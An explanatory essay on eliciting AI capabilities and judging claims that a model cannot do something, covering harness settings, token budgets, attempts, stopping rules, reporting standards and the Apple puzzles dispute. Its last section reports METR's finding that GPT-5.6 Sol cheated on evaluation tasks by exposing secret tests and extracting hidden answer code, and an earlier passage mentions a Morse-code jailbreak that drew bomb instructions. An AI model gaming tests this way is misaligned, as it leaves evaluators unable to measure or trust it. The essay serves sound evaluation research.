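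UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved results as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power. That figure covers the techniques in general, so it doesn't show which one to try first.

### Instructions and reasoning settings

The easiest change is to rewrite the instructions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several ways, because a score may reflect the phrasing. In the dispute over nested grammar, adding a few examples to the prompt was enough for older models to match people. In its protocol outline, UK AISI also tells researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, such as having the model reason step by step, but it gives no effect sizes.

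Reasoning effort sets how much a model works through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of effort and with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). The table gives the score and cost of each run.

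| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness and made the run cheaper, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter.

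Testers can mistake diminishing returns from one setting for a model's limit. In the Standard column, going from medium to high effort adds 16 points, and the next two steps add 4.5 and 3.4. A tester who had only that column could easily conclude that Astra's ceiling was somewhere in the mid-sixties, but a different change added another 36 points.

### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show

OpenAI had already found the likely cause with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff read the model's attempts and saw it spend a long time on each move without making progress. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

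Keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, since the score depends on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the harness caused the low score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that it did.

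The Astra result disproves any claim that the model can't learn these games. The model's weights were the same in both columns, any developer can use the settings, and the better score cost less. The extra memory is also hard to call an unfair advantage, because people remember their own reasoning between moves. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test.

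The headline scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. When both scores use the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. OpenAI reports only the joint effect of the two harness changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from these figures how much the saved reasoning and the compaction each contributed.

The 99.9% also doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of other models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had printed the comparison itself. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

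ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is reasonable to measure, but a low score there is evidence of how well a model manages with only its own notes, and people will read it as evidence of whether the model can learn a new game. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the conditions.

### Tools

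A better harness can also add tools. According to TNW, a harness that Nvidia built raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra wrote separate programs for each game, including one to find a way through a maze and another to predict where the guards would walk. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such help, so these results measure the model and its tools together.

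Giving a model more tools doesn't always help. Epoch's harness for the Erdős problems lets a model delegate work to copies of itself, keep a to-do list and search 476,000 mathematics papers offline. On a similar benchmark of open conjectures, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library of papers changed accuracy compared with a basic agent that had minimal tools. Epoch kept both in case future models make better use of them.

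### Number of attempts

A model that fails once may succeed the next time with the same prompt. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* in each of two runs. It solved 8 different problems across the two runs, so counting both raises its score from 13% to 17%.

Whether extra attempts should count depends on whether the user can identify and discard wrong answers. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on testing practice, recommends allowing many attempts where the threat makes them relevant, as in coding. An attacker can run twenty versions of a program and keep the one that works, whereas someone who gets twenty answers to a medical question has no easy way to choose among them.

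A few attempts provide little evidence about rare successes. If a model fails all three attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper end of a 95% interval). If it fails five out of five, the limit is 45%.

Extra attempts eventually stop helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined 32 runs of GPT-5 on a larger set of problems and ruled out the possibility that 100 more attempts would let it solve a great many more. Epoch pooled these with dozens of runs of other models and estimated that, even with more attempts, the models together would solve less than 70% of the problems. But that limit applied only to the models of the time. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page for Astra listed a 2026 Anthropic model at 83% on FrontierMath, though the two figures may not cover the same problems.

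### Token budget

Harness designers cap the tokens a model may use, and a model that reaches the cap gets the same zero as one that gave a wrong answer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI in March 2026, reports tests with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, far above the usual limits. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

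UK AISI then extended the work to other fields. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but that on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to the institute, extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running the code it has written.

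Tight token limits reduce a model's performance most on long tasks, because the tokens a model needs rise with the time the task would take a skilled person. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI also estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With a limit of 50 million, that length rises to about 14 hours.

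At the 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost under $60, but 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000. Work that would take a person weeks can need a billion tokens, which would cost at least $200 per attempt at the same rate.

### Two Erdős problems or five

The Erdős benchmark allows one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems under these rules, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and variations in the harness, and across all of them it solved 5:

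| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The costs suggest that the increase from 2 to 5 came more from the larger budget than from the extra tries. All four solutions to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's rules, however often Epoch had repeated the run. During the official run, Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős first raised in 1931, but it lost the credit when Epoch corrected the prices. Luck also played a part, since Astra failed two of its three attempts at each of problems 548 and 571.

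Epoch stresses that the figure of 5 is not a benchmark score. The budgets and the harness varied, and some problems got more attempts than others. The other four models did not get a second chance, and Astra's lead might be larger or smaller if they had.

It is also weak evidence about the other 63 problems. Epoch made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of them, about three per problem. If ten of those were like problem 548, with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, three attempts at each would still leave about three unsolved. Astra's failures in the official run also all ended because the budget ran out.

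By October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Anyone who took those 172 failures as a sign that the problems were beyond AI would have been proved wrong within two months, though this doesn't mean Astra could have solved them with more money.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can address two explanations for a model's failure that prompts often can't. A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, so the forum post recommends giving outside testers at least a version without the training that makes it refuse. A model may also need a little practice with an unfamiliar kind of task, so the post suggests optionally training it on similar tasks.

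The results with Astra and UK AISI's token budgets don't measure how much fine-tuning would add. METR expects testers could do considerably better with access to a model's weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service. Outside testers often have neither, so their findings usually support conclusions only about what people can get the model to do without fine-tuning it.

### Trying the method on a known case

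Testers can look for flaws in their method by trying it on a model that they already know can do the tasks. If the model does the tasks readily, this checks only that the harness works. A more demanding check is whether the method can elicit an ability that doesn't appear by default. For example, testers could train a copy of a model to fail a kind of task it used to do well, then see whether colleagues who don't know what was changed can elicit the ability.

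Problems 74 and 126 would make good controls for the Erdős harness. Astra solved them in all ten attempts, so if it failed both in a new version of the harness, that version would probably be faulty. The problems will be less useful for later models, which may have seen the published solutions in training.

The number of controls needed depends on how much certainty the decision requires. In the invented example earlier, good elicitation missed 5% of capable models. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 5%, testers need 59 known cases without a miss. For a miss rate below 1%, which a decision with very serious consequences might require, they need 299. Few teams will have that many, and the known cases may be easier than the disputed one, so the control test is better at detecting a bad elicitation method than at confirming a good one.

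### Reading the failures

The saved record of each attempt often shows why a model failed, which the score alone does not. METR (2024) sorts failures into three kinds. Spurious failures are easy to fix and have nothing to do with ability, such as when an agent saves a correct answer in the wrong folder. Real failures have no obvious fix. Trade-off failures have a fix that works on the task at hand but might cause trouble on others, such as telling the model never to stop early.

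Under METR's guidelines, testers correct every spurious failure, even during the final test, either by fixing the cause and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. They try in good faith to overcome real failures on the practice tasks, and any that remain in the final test count as failures.

Sorting spurious failures from real ones takes judgement, and it can change the result. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 tasks, and a reader finds 15 failures that are clearly spurious and 10 that might be. Counting the first group as passes gives a corrected score of 35%, and counting both groups gives 45%. If the developer has promised new safeguards at 40%, the ten ambiguous failures determine whether the model reaches that threshold. Two people should sort the failures separately, without knowing the threshold, and testers should report both scores.

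METR's 2024 *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that an experienced small team could do this kind of elicitation within a month. It acknowledges that the method is labour-intensive and can excuse real failures or miss limitations that never show up as one identifiable mistake. Attempts that run to 50 million tokens take far longer to read than attempts did in 2024, so testers now have to read a sample or have another model sort them first.

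### Stopping by a rule set in advance

Without a rule for when to stop, testers tend to stop when the result suits them. A developer who hopes a model is harmless may stop after the first failure, and a sceptic can always ask for one more prompt.

One approach is to look for the point at which more effort stops being worthwhile. Irregular, a company that ran cybersecurity tests alongside UK AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of the attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost starts high because small budgets produce few successes, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly into attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

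In the Erdős results, the cost per solved problem rose. The official run solved 2 problems for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the other 3 problems cost about $67,000 each. Stopping when the cost rises is sensible for deciding what is worth paying for, but it is too early for concluding that a model lacks the ability, because an attacker, or a mathematician who badly wants a proof, might pay $67,000.

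UK AISI is working on a method better suited to claims of inability, which would define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. The budget has to grow in large steps. In UK AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about 5 percentage points for each doubling. Adding 10% to the budget would then gain less than 1 point, and a tester would mistake that for a plateau.

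A workable rule for a test of dangerous abilities might read as follows, with numbers that a team should adjust to the stakes:

- Nobody draws a conclusion until the method has passed on the known cases.
- The team doubles the token budget until two doublings in a row bring no newly solved task.
- It tries every lever in the table at least once, together with the best settings found so far, and goes back to the token budget if any of them produces a clear gain.
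- A fresh reader finds no spurious failures in a random sample of 60 records.
- If time or money runs out first, the result is "not found with this much effort", and any safeguards stay.

The third item is included because of ARC-AGI-3, where raising the reasoning effort seemed to have almost stopped helping until somebody changed the harness. With a sample of 60, it is unlikely that more than about 5% of the failures are spurious. The last item matters most because a deadline is the most common reason for stopping, and it is not evidence about the model.

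### What regulators and companies require

These choices affect decisions about whether to release a model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that EU regulation and commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require rigorous risk assessment, and that major decisions depend on the results. The companies' documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, name the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. The companies then test whether a model has any of them.

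So a company's duty to add safeguards can depend on how well its own staff elicit a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies concerned, lists "proper elicitation of model capabilities" among the things that make an assessment valid. It also lists consistent testing protocols across models, which can conflict with proper elicitation. For example, the Standard harness was the same for every model, and testing with it missed more than a third of what Astra could do.

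To be enforceable, a requirement for proper elicitation should therefore state whose resources the testers must match, how large a budget is enough, whether fine-tuning is compulsory, and what happens if scores are still rising when the test ends. In that last case, UK AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets, since a single score is then only a lower bound. Model reports can also leave out details of the elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all of them were weak at listing the elicitation conditions.

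### Whether inability can ever be shown

Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. One of their examples is a system that gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, which came to light only after its release. Testers had presumably asked about bombs many times, but not in Morse code.

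Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, this doubt is hard to remove, because nobody can test a model under every set of conditions. The doubt also has a practical basis, because UK AISI found in 2026 that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. A test with a fixed token budget therefore misses more of what each new generation can do.

Developers reply that they don't need to search every condition. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with an older one already proved safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on a range of relevant tests, it is unlikely to be more dangerous. For more capable models, developers pick a step an attacker can't skip, such as practical laboratory work, and test whether the model helps novices do it. If it doesn't, any help it gives with the rest of the plan matters less.

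These are good arguments for models that are clearly behind the best, because they would fail only if a hidden ability were both large and confined to the dangerous task. Near the frontier the comparison is riskier, because of UK AISI's finding about newer models. If testers give an old and a new model the same small budget, they will underestimate the new one by more, and it may look safer than it is. Testers should compare the models at several budgets and check that the ranking holds at the largest.

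The two sides are partly talking about different claims. No test can establish that "this model cannot help anyone make a weapon", because that claim covers every prompt, tool and budget, including ones nobody has invented. A team can show that "people with these skills, using these tools and up to $1,000 of computing, did not get the model to do it in 300 attempts", and that may be enough for a decision if real attackers are unlikely to do much better.

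How often real attackers would do better depends on whether untried conditions tend to bring small gains or sudden jumps. UK AISI's curves are mostly smooth, so the next result is fairly predictable, but changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 produced a jump. If a model falls far short of a threshold after a careful search, its developer can reasonably treat the ability as absent for now and test again when better tools appear. If the model falls just short, the developer has not shown that it lacks the ability and should keep the safeguard.

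## Judging a published claim that a model cannot do something

Most people who rely on a claim of inability had no part in the testing. They read it in an abstract or a news story, perhaps a year after the test, and they can't go back and raise the token budget. But they can check whether the testers did enough to support it, by asking:

1. Which model did the testers use, down to the exact version, and on what date?
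2. What settings, tools and budget did the model have?
3. What did the testers try after the first failure?
4. Has any person or program solved these tasks under the same conditions?
5. Is the conclusion about the configuration they tested, or about something wider?

The most revealing detail is usually what the testers tried after the model first failed. A paper can give the model, date and settings in full and still describe one careless attempt, just as a school can log every minute of tutoring in the wrong skill. If nobody has solved the tasks, the problems may be impossible or the marking faulty.

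### How often papers give the answers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how much of this a reader can find in the academic literature. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 results, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education, and reported a numerical result. A language model extracted the data from the papers, and two people independently labelled a sample as a check.

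To measure how outdated the tested models were, the study used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

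That median depends heavily on an assumption. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the testing happened, so the researchers assumed that testing for the rest took place 180 days before publication. The median would have been 3.83 if they had assumed a full year, and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that state a date and whose model has a score, the median was 3.52. I trust the direction of the finding more than its size, although a positive gap is not surprising, since researchers can hardly ever test a model better than the best one available.

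The number of papers using very old models is harder to explain away. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of these named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT" without a version, which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5. Some of those papers may have used a better model, but readers can't tell.

The full texts are also thin on settings:

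| Information | Share of relevant papers that give it |
| --- | --- |
| How the authors prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| When the testing happened | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Abstracts, the only part many readers see, are worse. Only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models state whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so have risen by about 23% a year.

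Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions used models about as outdated as those in papers with positive conclusions. But using an outdated model weakens a negative conclusion more, because newer models can usually do what an older one could, while an older model's failure is weak evidence of what its successors can't do.

The researchers reran none of the tests and do not claim that any finding is wrong. A better model with reasoning switched on might have failed in the same way. But their audit shows that readers often can't tell which configuration failed.

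They also give a worked example of how small handicaps could add up. Starting from a score of 80.8% on a set of software-repair problems, they apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, no reasoning and no tools, and end at 9.9%. That figure is an estimate, because only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model version. But small losses can compound quickly. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% is left.

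### The proposed checklist

To fix the reporting, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which is still a draft open for comments. It covers:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of testing;
- why the authors chose that model from its family, what sort of AI the claim is about, and what they compared the model with;
- reasoning mode and effort, tools, the software around the model, and prompting;
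- the number of runs and sampling settings, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

The researchers suggest that journals reject without review any paper that does not state the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best available AI or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Stating all three takes about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead calls for rejection if the version or the test date is missing, and the researchers have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date should be compulsory under either rule, because claims that a model cannot do something quickly go out of date.

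The checklist has a more serious gap for judging claims of inability. None of its 13 headings covers what the testers tried after a failure, whether they read the failed attempts, or whether the tasks have solutions. The item on whether the conclusion fits the evidence comes closest. An author could fill in every line truthfully after trying one prompt once. Any reporting standard has this limitation, as does a school's log of Tier 2 sessions.

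### What zero successes can show

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can find errors in company accounts. In March 2026 they give it 20 sets of accounts, each with one planted error. The model gets one attempt at each, with default reasoning and no way to run code, and it finds none. They call their paper "Language Models Cannot Audit Accounts".

If the model's true success rate on such tasks is *p*, its chance of failing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

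Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer. So the team's result is compatible with a model that finds one error in ten, since such a model would fail all 20 tasks about 12% of the time. An auditor might find that model useful as a cheap first check.

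The formula holds only if the tasks are a random sample of the kind that the claim is about. If the team picked 20 unusually well-hidden errors, the bound applies only to errors like those. The sample size in the formula is the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. Three failed tries at each of the 20 tasks would produce 60 failures, but the team would still have tested the model on only 20 sets of accounts.

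Above all, the bound accounts only for chance variation in the one configuration tested. Suppose a second team gives the same model the same 20 tasks with a tool for running code, and the model finds 13 of the errors. The success rate without the tool is still probably below 14%, so the two results do not conflict, but the paper's title is false. Testing more tasks without the tool would not have shown this, just as 300 failures with one prompt are little evidence about how the model would do with a different prompt.

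### Wording the evidence supports

The first team's title needs to name a model, give a date and use the past tense. Saying that a model "cannot" do something requires much more work than the team did. The table shows how the wording could become stronger as the evidence does.

| What the team did | What they can write |
| --- | --- |
| 20 tasks, one attempt each, default settings, no tools | "In March 2026 this version of the model found none of 20 planted errors, working without code. Its success rate under these conditions is probably below 14%." |
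| Also worked through the levers of elicitation, from prompts to fine-tuning, then ran 60 new tasks with everything switched on | "We found no way to make the model succeed for up to $50 a task." |
| Also showed that accountants can find the errors, and that the same method draws the ability out of a model known to have it | "People with ordinary access to this version are unlikely to get it to find errors like these." |
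| Did all this with the best models of four developers | "None of the four models succeeded", with their names |

Even the last row doesn't support "AI cannot audit accounts", because the next model may come out within weeks.

A paper's title can be accurate without so many qualifications that it puts readers off. "Model X missed every planted error in 20 sets of accounts" is short and accurate. The narrow claim is often also the useful one. An accountant deciding whether to paste a client's spreadsheet into that model next week, without a code tool, can rely on the first row of the table.

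### Apple's puzzles

A dispute over work done at Apple shows how the five questions apply to a real claim. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

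The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, had no tools, and had to write out every move for a program to check. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also started using fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

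The paper is much better than most on models, settings and budget. It is weak on the last two questions, because the researchers did not make sure that every puzzle had a solution, and they concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

In reply, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the help of Anthropic's Claude, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The researchers had been marking models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a retest of the Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, gives the general rule that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across.

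Lawsen also argued that a long list of moves exceeds the output limit. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. He had first put the maximum at six or seven disks, assuming that a model must rewrite the whole list at every step, but corrected this after readers objected. The correction weakens his case because most models failed before nine disks, so he then had to argue that they cut their answers short by choice. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

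Finally, he asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for proper statistics.

The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this report to defend the original study in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The report is a good reason to distrust the reply's calculations, but the impossible puzzles still have no solution.

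**The revision.** Shojaee and colleagues then dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They described the River Crossing change as a matter of the puzzle's "structure" and did not mention that the puzzles had no solution. They kept their main conclusion and gave more evidence for it:

- The models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, which has a solution in 11 moves.
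- With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before the output limit mattered.
- Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words did not prevent the collapse.

The early mistakes are strong evidence against the output limit as the explanation, but weaker evidence that the models lose some ability at a critical size, because a steady rate of small slips can produce the same collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 31 moves without an error in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves in about 0.003%. Removing the randomness doesn't rule this out, since a model can still slip without it. But a steady rate doesn't explain why Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, since the first slip should come about equally late in both.

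The two sides also disagree about whether to allow tools. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded them, as a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration, and they note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. If so, writing such a program is poor evidence of reasoning. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when products like ChatGPT come with a code interpreter. Both positions are sensible, but they concern different claims. The 2025 models could produce the moves for 15 disks by writing a program, but they could not reliably work through a few hundred moves without one.

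The narrow finding has held up, and the impossible puzzles are gone from the paper. The general claim has held up less well. Shojaee and colleagues describe their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a forum post by a critic who reproduced some of the results before replying, gives the main objection in its title. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the four puzzles with 2026 models. The study is therefore a result about those models under those rules, and it doesn't show what current systems can do.

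### Crediting an ability that is absent

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and report an ability that a model doesn't have, for example by using questions whose answers were in its training data. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and others of 255 studies, in which researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to commercial models in a single year. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because of a related concern. On an American school mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024, but the models did worse, possibly because the older questions were in their training data.

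A model can also get the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's test has more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

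METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how to score those attempts:

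| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement, and it thinks its tasks are too short to reliably measure anything near 270 hours.

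The clearest error is to count the cheating as success. A model that copies the expected answer has shown that it can find the answer, which is a worrying skill but not the one under test. Counting the cheating as failure can also bias the result, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The estimate of 11.3 hours may therefore be too low. Transformer notes that that estimate would put Sol level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

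Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated works badly here, because they include all the data on several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. Leaving them out does seem a fair compromise, and it resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding answers that weren't real attempts at the task. It would be better to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run those tasks again. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

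METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, which is itself a claim that a model cannot do something. The time-horizon test could not support that claim, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR writes that it does "not believe" Sol has reached this level, and stronger wording would have been a mistake given this evidence.
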